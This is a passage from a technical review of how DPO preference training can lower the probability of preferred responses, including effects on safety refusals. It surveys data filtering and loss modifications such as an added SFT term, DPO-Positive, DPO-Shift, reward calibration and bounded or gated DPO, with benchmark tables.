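The human-labelled data also show that off-policy pairs can be safer than on-policy ones. A clear contrast between the two responses apparently mattered more than their source, even though the squeezing effect suggests that using text from other sources as the rejected response is risky.

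Differences in training somewhat complicate the comparison between the remedies. The filtered data contains about 18 pairs (5% of 370), which fit into one batch of 32, so one epoch is a single update. The runs on human-labelled data used a learning rate five times lower than the others. Smaller or fewer steps could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but not why they rose.

Keeping only the pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal might have worked just as well as filtering by CHES score. The judge had already labelled every answer, so this simpler filter wouldn't require calculating any embeddings. The comparison doesn't include this filter or a random 5% of the pairs, so it doesn't show how much the CHES score itself contributes. The score would be more useful for data where no judge can sort responses into two clear types.

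### Limits of the experiment

The experiment used two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, and about 370 training prompts from one benchmark. All the prompts were unsafe, whereas developers normally mix safety data with much more preference data of other kinds. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO generally makes models less safe, and they note that developers have used it successfully, including for Llama 3.

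The learning rate may also have made the drop in refusals larger. Razin and colleagues considered five rates and used the highest one that lowered the loss after one epoch. It was 50 times the rate in their main UltraFeedback runs. Training that changed the model less would probably have caused a smaller drop.

Refusal rates on unsafe prompts also can't show whether a remedy makes a model refuse too much. A model that refuses every request would score 100%. *DOG-DPO* (2026), a paper on selecting safety data for DPO, checks for this by measuring refusals on 250 safe prompts from XSTest and testing general knowledge on another benchmark. The SORRY-Bench experiment has no such check, so some of the gain from filtering could come from indiscriminate refusals.

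### Later work on safety preference data

Several later papers bear on parts of this result, although their experiments differ too much from the original to count as replications.

The closest parallel is *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which studied refusals in Hausa, a West African language. It ran DPO with refusals as chosen responses and compliant answers as rejected ones. After DPO, the model refused every harmful test prompt, as it had after SFT, and only 11% of harmless ones. This agrees with the finding that pairing a refusal with a compliant answer doesn't reduce refusals.

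However, the wording of the refusals got much worse. After SFT alone, 32% or 45% of the answers to harmful prompts were of high or medium quality, depending on the training data. After DPO, 94–95% of the refusals were of low quality, about as bad as those of the untuned model. Probability may have moved from fluent refusals to clumsy ones, which would be a form of displacement that doesn't change the decision to refuse. The quality scores alone can't confirm this, since they don't measure how the probability of the chosen responses changed.

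DPO can also reduce refusals for a much simpler reason. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports DPO runs on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers to their own questions. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in a model whose pretraining had ended with web text, and by 6.8 points in one whose pretraining had ended with safety data. The size of the loss varied between tests:

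| Test | Web text last | Safety data last |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| BeaverTails | 10.2 | 7.7 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 15.5 | 11.7 |

Users of such a site may well prefer helpful answers to refusals, in which case training on their preferences should reduce refusals. So these drops in refusals are not evidence of displacement. They show that the preference pairs need to be examined before a drop in refusals after DPO is attributed to the loss function.

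*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) raises the separate concern that DPO stops reinforcing safe answers too early, because the weight on a pair shrinks as its margin grows. According to the paper, this is a problem because a fairly small set of safety examples, often mostly in English, has to prepare a model for an almost unlimited range of attacks. But a smaller weight shrinks the updates to both responses equally, so it can explain why refusals stop becoming more likely, but not why they become less likely.

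#### Selecting pairs with a clear safety gap

Some developers now select safety pairs by how much the two responses differ in safety. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025), which presents a lightweight way to correct a model's safety behaviour, applies two filters based on a risk score. The first drops pairs whose responses have similar scores, because these can destabilise training. The second drops pairs whose chosen response is still unsafe. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the first filter would have removed most pairs with two refusals, and the second would have removed those with two compliant answers.

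The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar rules for a Japanese family of models. The developers sample several answers to each prompt and have another model, gpt-oss-120b, rate each answer's safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They keep a pair only if the chosen response scores above 3 and at least one point more than the rejected one, and neither response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

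The length rule is meant to stop the model from learning to prefer answers of a certain length. It may also help against displacement, since pairs with a high unnormalised CHES score often have a much longer rejected response. The one-point gap is a weak requirement because two refusals rated 5 and 4 still pass.

Two answers can differ greatly in safety but share most of their words, for instance if one adds a single dangerous detail. A filter based on safety scores would keep such a pair even if the model's hidden embeddings of the two answers were almost identical.

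Pairs without a safety gap are probably common in ordinary preference data. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compares about 5,000 preference votes on clinical answers with clinicians' safety ratings of the same answers. In 46% of the votes, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one for harmlessness, and in 39% it scored no higher for accuracy and agreement with medical guidelines. Most of these cases were ties, since the chosen answer scored lower in only 4.0% and 2.1% of votes, respectively. In about a fifth of the votes, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. These figures don't establish how many of the pairs would cause displacement, because answers with equal ratings may not be similar.

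### When the unsafe response gains probability

Yuan and colleagues warned that DPO can also make an unsafe rejected response more likely, even as the margin between the preferred and rejected responses grows.

Suppose a model assigns one refusal a probability of 0.20 and one unsafe answer 0.01. Training raises these to 0.60 and 0.02. The refusal is now 30 times as likely as the unsafe answer instead of 20 times, so the margin has grown by 0.41 and the loss has fallen. The chosen response has tripled in probability, so there is no displacement, but the model now gives the unsafe answer twice as often.

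## Fixes that hold up the chosen response

The most direct way to stop the chosen response from losing probability is to reward its probability in the loss. Developers of several open models do this by adding an SFT term. Some other losses add a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model, and others set a target for its log-ratio.

### The SFT term

The SFT term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$. Many papers call it a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. With it, the loss for one pair becomes

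$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln\sigma(\beta m) - \alpha \ln\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x).$$

The loss now depends on how likely the chosen response is, not just on the margin. Policies A and B in the three-response example both had a DPO loss of 0.626. With $\alpha = 0.0125$, the loss is 0.632 for A and 0.666 for B, so minimising it favours A, the policy that kept the chosen response likely.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the term adds $\alpha$ to the chosen response's weight in the gradient and doesn't change the rejected response's weight. Each step therefore adds about $\eta\alpha\lVert g^+\rVert^2$ to the chosen log-probability and $\eta\alpha\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ to the rejected one, on top of DPO's own changes.

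In the earlier example, the squared norms are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's weight $w$ is 0.05 at the start of training, so the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $4\alpha - 0.05$ and the rejected one in proportion to $5\alpha - 0.20$. The chosen log-probability stops falling once $\alpha$ reaches 0.0125, and the rejected one also rises once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.04.

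| $\alpha$ | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −0.050 | −0.200 | +0.150 |
| 0.0125 | 0 | −0.138 | +0.138 |
| 0.025 | +0.050 | −0.075 | +0.125 |
| 0.04 | +0.110 | 0 | +0.110 |
| 0.2 | +0.750 | +0.800 | −0.050 |

The margin grows more slowly as $\alpha$ increases, and it shrinks when $\alpha$ is above 0.15. More generally, the SFT term reduces the change in the margin whenever plain DPO would lower the chosen response's probability, which is when the term is needed. The term contributes $\alpha(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle)$ to that change, and this quantity is negative in those cases.

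A fixed $\alpha$ also becomes relatively stronger during training, because the two thresholds in the example, $0.25w$ and $0.8w$, shrink with $w$ as the margin grows. If the gradients stayed the same, an $\alpha$ of 0.025 would start to raise the rejected response at a margin of about 8 and stop the margin from growing at about 24. This could explain why Chen and colleagues often saw both responses rise under CPO, which has an SFT term. SLiC-HF also has an SFT term, and it is the only term left once the margin reaches a set value, because the term that separates the pair then drops to zero.

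Adding an SFT term prevents the decline in practice. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries, the log-probability of the chosen responses rose consistently under CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which all include an SFT term, but fell under DPO.

### Results on reasoning tasks

Pang and colleagues report the largest benefits. They divide the SFT term by the length of the response, so its weight on the response's log-probability is $\alpha/|y^+|$. They tried $\alpha$ from 0.25 to 2 and settled on 1, with $\beta = 0.1$. For a solution of 100 tokens, the SFT term adds only 0.01 to DPO's initial weight of 0.05. In the worked example, this addition would be slightly too small to stop the decline at first, but large enough once the margin reached about 4.

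The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama 2 70B Chat before training and after one round of training on the same kind of pairs.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on chosen responses, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |

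With the SFT term, the chosen log-probability rose on all three tasks. On GSM8K the rejected log-probability fell, so the two did not rise together, as they can when the SFT term has a large weight. Three further rounds, each using new solutions from the latest model, brought GSM8K accuracy to 81.6%.

Running SFT before DPO did not replace the SFT term in the loss, because without that term nothing keeps the probability of the chosen responses from falling during DPO. With the term included, accuracy was 73.1% with or without prior SFT.

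The higher accuracy may not come from preventing displacement, though. On MATH, adding the term improved accuracy by 5.3 points, even though plain DPO had slightly raised the chosen log-probability and there was no average decline to prevent. SFT alone did almost as well, so part of the benefit may come from more training on correct solutions. On GSM8K, imitation alone can't explain the result, because DPO with the term clearly beat both SFT and plain DPO.

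Pang and colleagues also limit their claim to data generated mostly by the model itself, where both responses start out fairly likely. They are unsure whether the term is necessary for responses from other sources.

### The SFT term as protection against uncertain rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason for the term. Overoptimization means that training pushes a language model toward responses that a learned reward wrongly scores highly, such as unfamiliar ones. DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward can have the same kind of errors.

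They set up a contest between the language model and an adversary that picks the reward model. The adversary has to fit the preference data but otherwise tries to make the language model's responses look bad compared with those of a baseline. Since the data reveal little about unseen responses, the adversary can give those a low reward, which removes the incentive to move there. Formally, the problem is

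$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\;\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + \mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r),$$

where $y$ comes from the language model $\pi$, $y_0$ comes from the baseline, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{D}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward model $r$ fits the data, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the adversary.

This looks very different from DPO with an SFT term, but Liu and colleagues derive one from the other in three steps:

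1. Under some conditions on the set of reward models, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter.
2. For a fixed reward model, the best language model is the usual RLHF solution. Its reward minus the KL penalty is $\beta\ln Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt.
3. The baseline's reward is $\beta\ln(\pi(y_0\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0\mid x)) + \beta\ln Z(x)$. Subtracting it cancels $Z(x)$ and leaves $-\beta\ln\pi(y_0\mid x)$ plus a constant.

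The term that fits the data becomes the DPO loss, and the rest becomes an SFT loss on the baseline's responses with weight $\kappa\beta$. If the baseline consists of the chosen responses, that loss is the SFT term with $\alpha = \kappa\beta$.

Liu and colleagues prove that with $N$ preference pairs and suitable settings, the trained model's expected true reward falls below a comparison model's by at most an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$. The guarantee assumes that training finds the exact solution and that the data cover the comparison model's responses well enough, though they need not cover every possible response. The bound contains a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. For $R = 5$, this is about 22,000, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to the amount of data a developer needs. The theorem bounds the reward, not the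 chosen response's log-probability.

The experiments followed the training recipes of two Zephyr chat models with about 7 billion parameters, using $\kappa = 0.005$. At the start of training, this value makes the weight on the chosen response only 1% larger than the weight on the rejected one, whereas the worked example needs 25%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weights would differ by 25% only at a margin of about 39. Even so, the chosen responses ended up notably more likely than under plain DPO with both recipes.

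| Measure | Beta series, DPO | Beta series, with SFT term | Gemma series, DPO | Gemma series, with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

GPT-4 also compared answers to 150 held-out prompts and preferred the model with the SFT term 56% of the time in the beta series and 54% in the gemma series. With so few prompts, neither result is clearly different from 50%. The beta series used off-policy data from UltraFeedback, so it offers some evidence on the question Pang and colleagues left open. The term helped there too, but far less than on GSM8K.

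### Use in released models

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta added the term to the DPO loss, with a coefficient of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, to preserve the desired formatting and keep the chosen log-probability from falling. Meta also removed special formatting tokens, such as those that mark the end of a reply, from the DPO loss. These tokens occur in both responses, so DPO pushes their probability up and down at once. Leaving them in sometimes made the model repeat itself at the end of an answer or stop abruptly.

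The effect of a 0.2 coefficient depends heavily on whether the term is divided by response length. Responses in Meta's preference data averaged 284 tokens. With the division, the term would add about 0.0007 to an initial DPO weight of 0.05. Without it, the chosen response would have five times the weight of the rejected one, and in the worked example both responses would become more likely while the margin shrank. The Llama 3 developers describe their term as similar to Pang's, which suggests they divide by length.

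The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes displacement in Nvidia's own DPO runs. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell consistently, even when the chosen ones were good. Longer training also tended to raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another. Nvidia's developers added an SFT term partly to keep the model from moving far away from the preference data, which didn't come from the reference model.

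Their SFT weights were very small, between 0.00001 and 0.001, but so was their $\beta$, between 0.0003 and 0.003. DPO's initial weight is half of $\beta$, so if the SFT loss sums over tokens, the largest SFT weight could be more than six times DPO's initial weight at the smallest $\beta$. An SFT coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $\beta$ and how the losses handle length.

A drawback of adding an SFT term is that the chosen response must be good enough to imitate, because the term trains the model to imitate it. DPO alone requires only that the chosen response be better than the rejected one. Nvidia's developers therefore used a reward model to select pairs with a high-quality chosen response wherever they had no correct answer to check against.

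The DPO stage, which included the SFT term, changed Nemotron's scores only slightly. GSM8K accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.5%, and the MT-Bench score fell from 7.99 to 7.90. These scores can't isolate the effect of the SFT term because they compare the model before and after DPO, not DPO with and without the term.

Developers continued to use the term in 2025. To build *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), a model that evaluates other models' answers, developers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on pairs of written critiques and judgements. They tried coefficients of 0.5 and 1 and chose 1. The *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025), which covers a family of models from China Telecom, gives the same settings as Llama 3, a coefficient of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$. The report calls the term crucial for performance, citing Pang and colleagues.

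### DPO-Positive

An SFT term keeps pushing even when the chosen response is already far more likely than before training. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed, adds a penalty only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. In the form that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss for one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta m - \lambda\max(0,\,-a^+)\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the chosen response's log-ratio and $\lambda$ is a positive constant. If $a^+$ is positive, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. If $a^+$ is negative, the weight on the chosen response is $1 + \lambda/\beta$ times the weight on the rejected one.

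In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen response would stop falling for $\lambda$ of at least 0.025, and the rejected response would start to rise for $\lambda$ above 0.08. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, both weights shrink together as training separates the pair, and their ratio stays the same. The penalty in DPO-Positive therefore doesn't become relatively stronger over time, as the SFT term tends to.

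The reference probability acts as a soft floor. The loss does nothing to stop the chosen response's probability from falling from a peak as long as it remains above the reference, as it did on average in the InternVL3 run. The loss can also still reward a fall below the reference if the rejected response's probability falls enough. With $\lambda = 0.05$, policy B's loss rises from 0.626 to 0.681, while policy A's stays at 0.626. But if B's rejected probability dropped from 0.01 to about 0.003, the two losses would be equal again, even though B's chosen response would still be at a tenth of its original probability.

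In Yuan's runs on Reddit summaries, the chosen log-probability rose consistently under DPO-Positive. The penalty pushes up a chosen response's probability only while it is below the reference model's, so the rise may mean that raising the probability of some chosen responses also raised that of others.

### Cal-DPO and fixed targets

The DPO loss doesn't determine the absolute size of the implicit rewards, so Cal-DPO adds squared penalties that pull the chosen response's log-ratio towards a positive target and the rejected response's towards a negative one. A pair that meets both targets can't have displacement, because its chosen response is more probable than under the reference model.

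However, training may not reach those targets. A chosen response that starts with a probability of 0.4 can have a log-ratio of at most 0.92, because its probability can't exceed 1, so a target of 5 would be out of reach. The log-ratio of a long response can usually rise further, but a large target then pushes the model to make one particular wording much more likely, even if other wordings are just as good.

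Targets don't remove gradient entanglement either. Suppose the target log-ratios are +5 for the chosen response and −5 for the rejected one. Both responses start equally far from their targets, so the squared penalties initially give them equal weights, as DPO does. In the worked example, the chosen response's log-ratio would therefore fall at first. Its weight would grow as it moved away from its target, while the rejected response's weight would shrink. If we leave out the DPO part of the loss and keep the gradients fixed, the chosen response's log-ratio would stop falling at about −0.1, when the rejected one's had reached about −0.9.

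Like Cal-DPO, the SPPO loss that Yuan and colleagues tested uses squared penalties with targets of opposite signs. On the Reddit summaries, SPPO raised the chosen log-probability and lowered the rejected one. This supports the general idea, although the experiment didn't test Cal-DPO itself.

### Anchored preference optimization

All of these methods assume that the chosen response should keep its probability. This can be wrong. If a weak model wrote both responses in a pair, the chosen one may still be worse than what the model being trained would write, and making it more likely would lower the quality of that model's answers.

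Anchored preference optimization (APO) comes in two versions. APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and is meant for data in which the chosen responses are better than the model's own. APO-down is meant for data in which the model's own responses are better, and is designed to lower the probability of both responses, with a stronger push on the rejected one.

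The version of APO determines which way the loss pushes the chosen response's probability, but the probability may not move that way. APO-zero gives the two responses equal weights at the start of training, so in the worked example the chosen response's probability would again fall at first. With $\beta = 0.1$ and fixed gradients, it would keep falling until the rejected response's log-ratio was about −10.

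APO also requires someone to judge whether the chosen responses are better than the model's own, and preference labels don't provide that comparison. The result can vary within a dataset and change as the model improves, so one version of APO may not suit every pair or the whole training run.

### What happens to unseen responses

Holding up the chosen response's probability doesn't determine where the rejected response's probability goes. In the three-response example, suppose the chosen response stays at 0.40 and the rejected one falls from 0.40 to 0.01. The other responses gain 0.39, and neither an SFT term on the chosen response nor any of the anchors distinguishes the good responses among them from the bad.

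With long responses, an anchor directly constrains even less of the model's distribution, because nearly all the probability lies on responses outside the dataset. The anchor can still help if raising the chosen response's probability also raises that of similar good answers, but this depends on the model's representations. A higher chosen probability therefore does not necessarily make the model better. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, the SFT term helped less than filtering the data.

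Liu and colleagues mention the option of using the initial model's own responses as the baseline in the SFT term, which would act more directly on unseen responses. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the term then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ plus a constant, so it penalises lost probability across all the responses the reference model tends to produce, including bad ones. Their experiments used the chosen responses instead.

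## Fixes that rebalance or limit the push on the rejected response

Another group of methods slows the decline by weakening or limiting the push on the rejected response. In their developers' experiments, most of these methods leave the chosen responses with more probability than DPO does. The evidence that they also improve the model's answers is weaker, because most of the benchmark gains are small and the largest was measured against a DPO model that did no better than guessing on some tests.

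### DPO-Shift

DPO-Shift, by Yang and colleagues, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. With $a^+$ and $a^-$ for the two log-ratios, the loss for one pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta a^+ - f\beta a^-\right).$$

The rejected response now has $f$ times the weight of the chosen one. In the worked example with squared norms 4 and 9 and inner product 5, the chosen log-probability changes in proportion to $4 - 5f$ and the rejected one in proportion to $5 - 9f$. The chosen log-probability no longer falls when $f$ is 0.8 or lower, but the rejected one also rises when $f$ is below about 0.56.

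Values of $f$ closer to 1 wouldn't stop the decline in this example, but they can limit it over a long training run, because the loss penalises a decline in both log-ratios together. If both fall by 100 and $f$ is 0.95, the expression inside the sigmoid falls by $5\beta$ and the loss rises.

Compared with a DPO step from the same model, a DPO-Shift step adds an amount proportional to $(1-f)\langle g^+, g^-\rangle$ to the chosen log-probability and $(1-f)(\langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \lVert g^-\rVert^2)$ to the margin. Yang and colleagues estimated both quantities for a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, using held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The first was positive for 71.4% of the pairs and the second was negative for 81.7%, so a DPO-Shift step should usually leave the chosen response with a higher probability than a DPO step would, but with a smaller margin.

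Their training runs were consistent with this. Lower values of $f$ made the chosen responses more likely, but the model ranked fewer pairs correctly. At 0.99, the chosen responses were already clearly more likely than under DPO, with almost no loss in ranking accuracy. When they tried $f = 1.05$, which pushes harder on the rejected response than DPO does, the model soon produced unreadable text.

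The effect on answer quality is less consistent. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings, including schedules that change $f$ during training, and scored the models on MT-Bench. Seven settings beat DPO for Llama 3 8B, and three did for Qwen 2 7B. The best setting for Llama scored 6.74 against DPO's 6.51, and a different setting was best for Qwen, scoring 7.04 against 6.88. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, so picking the best of 16 settings probably exaggerates the gain.

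With $f$ fixed at 0.95, Llama's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was less than a quarter of what it was with DPO, but its MT-Bench score was 6.44, slightly lower than with DPO.

DPO-Shift did better in direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1. However, the judge model's prompt included a reference answer from the dataset and instructions to consider how close each answer came to it. This favours any method that keeps the dataset's chosen responses likely.

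### Reward calibration

A fixed $f$ can't suit every stage of training, because the right balance depends on the gradients. Reward calibration, by Chen and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training. It moves them toward the middle of the disentanglement band, where the response with the larger gradient gets the smaller weight.

The method works with many losses. Each training step goes as follows:

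1. Compute the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.
2. Calculate the weights that the loss gives them and the ratio $r = d^+/d^-$. For DPO, $r$ is always 1.
3. Estimate the two gradient norms from the model's final layer and calculate the target ratio $r^* = \lVert g^-\rVert/\lVert g^+\rVert$.
4. Smooth both ratios with a moving average over recent steps, because estimates from single pairs are noisy.
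5. Multiply the chosen response's weight by $c = \sqrt{r^*/r}$ and divide the rejected response's weight by $c$, which brings their ratio to $r^*$.
6. Update the parameters with the usual optimiser.

Step 5 changes the gradient but not the value of the loss. To do this, Chen and colleagues replace the chosen log-probability $z$ with

$$c\,z + (1-c)\,\mathrm{sg}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}(z)$ has the same value as $z$ but counts as a constant when the gradient is computed. The expression equals $z$, but its slope is $c$. The rejected log-probability gets the same treatment with $1/c$.

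In the worked example, the gradient norms are 2 and 3, so $r^*$ is 1.5 and $c$ is about 1.22. DPO changes the chosen log-probability by −1 and the rejected one by −4, up to a common factor. After calibration, the changes are

$$1.22\times 4 - 0.82\times 5 \approx +0.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.22\times 5 - 0.82\times 9 \approx -1.2.$$

The margin grows by 2 instead of 3, but the chosen response no longer loses probability.

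Applied to DPO with exact norms, the calibrated step points in the direction

$$\frac{g^+}{\lVert g^+\rVert} - \frac{g^-}{\lVert g^-\rVert}.$$

Yuan and colleagues had already suggested normalising the two gradients in this way. To first order, the chosen log-probability then changes in proportion to $\lVert g^+\rVert(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the cosine between the gradients, so that log-probability can't fall. The smoothing in step 4 weakens this guarantee, because the average ratio may be wrong for an unusual pair.

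In Chen's runs on models from Pythia 410M to Mistral 7B, calibration made it more common for the rejected response's probability to fall without the chosen response's probability falling too, usually after a short initial phase. Calibration increased training time modestly, from 11 to about 11.4 hours for Mistral 7B and from 50 to 59 minutes for full training of Pythia 410M.

The table shows average benchmark scores for DPO with and without calibration. The Pythia average covers four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the other averages also include two maths tests.

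| Model | DPO | DPO with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 26.9 | 28.4 to 29.0, depending on the smoothing |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.8 | 45.3 |

The large gain on Mistral is measured against a DPO model that scored only 22.7% on ARC, a test of mostly four-option questions on which guessing gives about 25%. Yet the same DPO model solved 37.6% of the GSM8K maths problems, almost as many as the calibrated model. A model trained with DDRO, a different loss, had exactly the same scores as the DPO model on ARC and two other tests. These odd results may come from a fault in the runs or the evaluation rather than from displacement.

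Five other losses averaged 35.9 to 36.4 on Mistral without calibration, and calibration changed these averages by at most 0.4 points. Calibration therefore raised DPO to the level of the alternatives but not above it.

Chen and colleagues also compared answers from Pythia 2.8B on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with DeepSeek V3.2 as judge. Calibration gave a win rate of 70.6% when applied to the DPO model and 51.4% when applied to a model trained with DIL-BCE, which already kept the chosen response's probability from falling. This is better evidence that calibration improves outputs, and the benefit is largest where the theory predicts, but it comes from one small model.

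### Bounded DPO

Instead of reweighting the rejected response, Cho and colleagues limit how much the loss can improve through its suppression. In the DPO loss, they replace the trained model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ again be the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities relative to the reference model. The loss for one pair is then

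$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln x_1 - \beta\ln(\lambda x_2 + 1 - \lambda)\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the trained model's share of the mixture. With $\lambda = 1$ this is ordinary DPO.

If the rejected response's probability drops to zero, the second logarithm only falls to $\ln(1-\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.659, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. The two policies from the three-response example have the same DPO loss, but with this change policy A gets 0.653 and policy B gets 0.778, which is worse than the starting model's 0.693.

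The loss also puts a lower bound on the chosen response's probability. If the loss for a pair is no higher than at the start, $x_1$ must be at least $\lambda x_2 + 1 - \lambda$, and so at least $1-\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, a small drop for a long text. Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with one pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so the bound may not hold for every pair.

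In Cho's 100-epoch test, DPO made both the chosen and rejected responses less likely, while bounded DPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. DPO-Positive and DPO with an SFT term had the same effect as bounded DPO, but the SFT term moved the model much further from the reference. In the next table, IFEval measures how well models follow precise instructions. The models in the first two columns were trained on UltraFeedback, and those in the last column were trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems.

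| Method | IFEval, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO came first each time, and on the small model it beat DPO at every value of $\lambda$ that Cho and colleagues tried. But they ran each setting only once, and IFEval has 541 prompts, so chance alone could produce differences of about two points. Bounded DPO's lead over DPO on IFEval is no larger than that.

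### Gates for rejected responses that are already unlikely

If the squeezing effect is the problem, only rejected responses that are already unlikely need a weaker push. Two methods scale the rejected log-ratio separately for each pair, with a factor that shrinks as the response becomes less likely. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta a^+ - g\,\beta a^-\right), \qquad g = \sigma\left(50\,(s - \tau)\right),$$

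where $s$ summarises the rejected response's token probabilities and $\tau$ is a threshold. The gradient computation treats $g$ as a constant. In one version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities and $\tau$ is 0.1. The gate is then 0.99 at a mean of 0.2, 0.5 at 0.1 and 0.08 at 0.05. The other version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, which picks up a few very unlikely tokens in an otherwise likely response. Its threshold is 0.005, and its gate never falls below 0.44.

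The gate also makes the chosen response's weight shrink more slowly, because a smaller contribution from the rejected response keeps the expression inside the sigmoid smaller. When the gate is nearly closed, the loss is close to $-\ln\sigma(\beta a^+)$, which only rewards the chosen response. Part of the gate's benefit may therefore come from rewarding the chosen response directly, as an SFT term does.

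The table shows changes in log-probability for Pythia 410M on Anthropic's preference data. The last column covers responses unrelated to the pair.

| Method | Chosen | Margin | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | +14.5 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | +14.8 | −25.1 |
| IPO | −1.0 | +8.5 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | +7.8 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO, geometric mean | +1.2 | +8.5 | −1.4 |
| Gated DPO, 10th percentile | +1.3 | +8.9 | −3.9 |

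Gating stopped the decline in the preferred response's probability and didn't harm unrelated responses, but it produced a smaller margin. Cal-DPO did almost as well without a gate. DPO-Shift barely helped here, so its success on Llama 3 8B doesn't carry over to every model and dataset.

With gating, the chosen responses gained probability for all four models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, on both datasets. There was little to fix in LLaMA 7B, since DPO without gating lowered the chosen log-probability by only 0.06 on one dataset and raised it by 1.1 on the other.

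The evidence on output quality is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged responses to 30 UltraFeedback prompts from models trained with gated and ungated versions of several losses. The gated models won all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%, but the comparisons are far from independent because they share the same prompts.

#### Cooling-Weighted DPO

The first of these gates closely resembles an earlier method, Cooling-Weighted DPO, from *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*. Its factor is $\sigma((\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}})/\tau)$, where $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the point below which a response counts as easy, and $\tau$ here sets how gradually the factor changes. Both methods use the same information, since $\bar\ell$ is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

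Cooling-Weighted DPO also changes the SFT stage by adding a penalty whenever the rejected responses' average negative log-probability is below a threshold. The penalty lowers these responses' probability until the average reaches the threshold, and then has no effect. The paper describes it as protecting rejected responses from becoming too unlikely, which is the opposite of what the formula does.

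The experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model than in most of this work, and averaged results over five runs. GPT-4o made the rejected captions by introducing small errors into good ones. After DPO, the most likely next token often had a probability above 80%, compared with 50–60% when the cooling weight was used. Scores also improved. The table compares the full method with DPO and two reduced versions. CIDEr measures how closely image captions match human ones, and MMMU and MMBench test broader understanding of images.

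| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| Full method | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |
| Fixed weight instead of cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6 | 88.3 |
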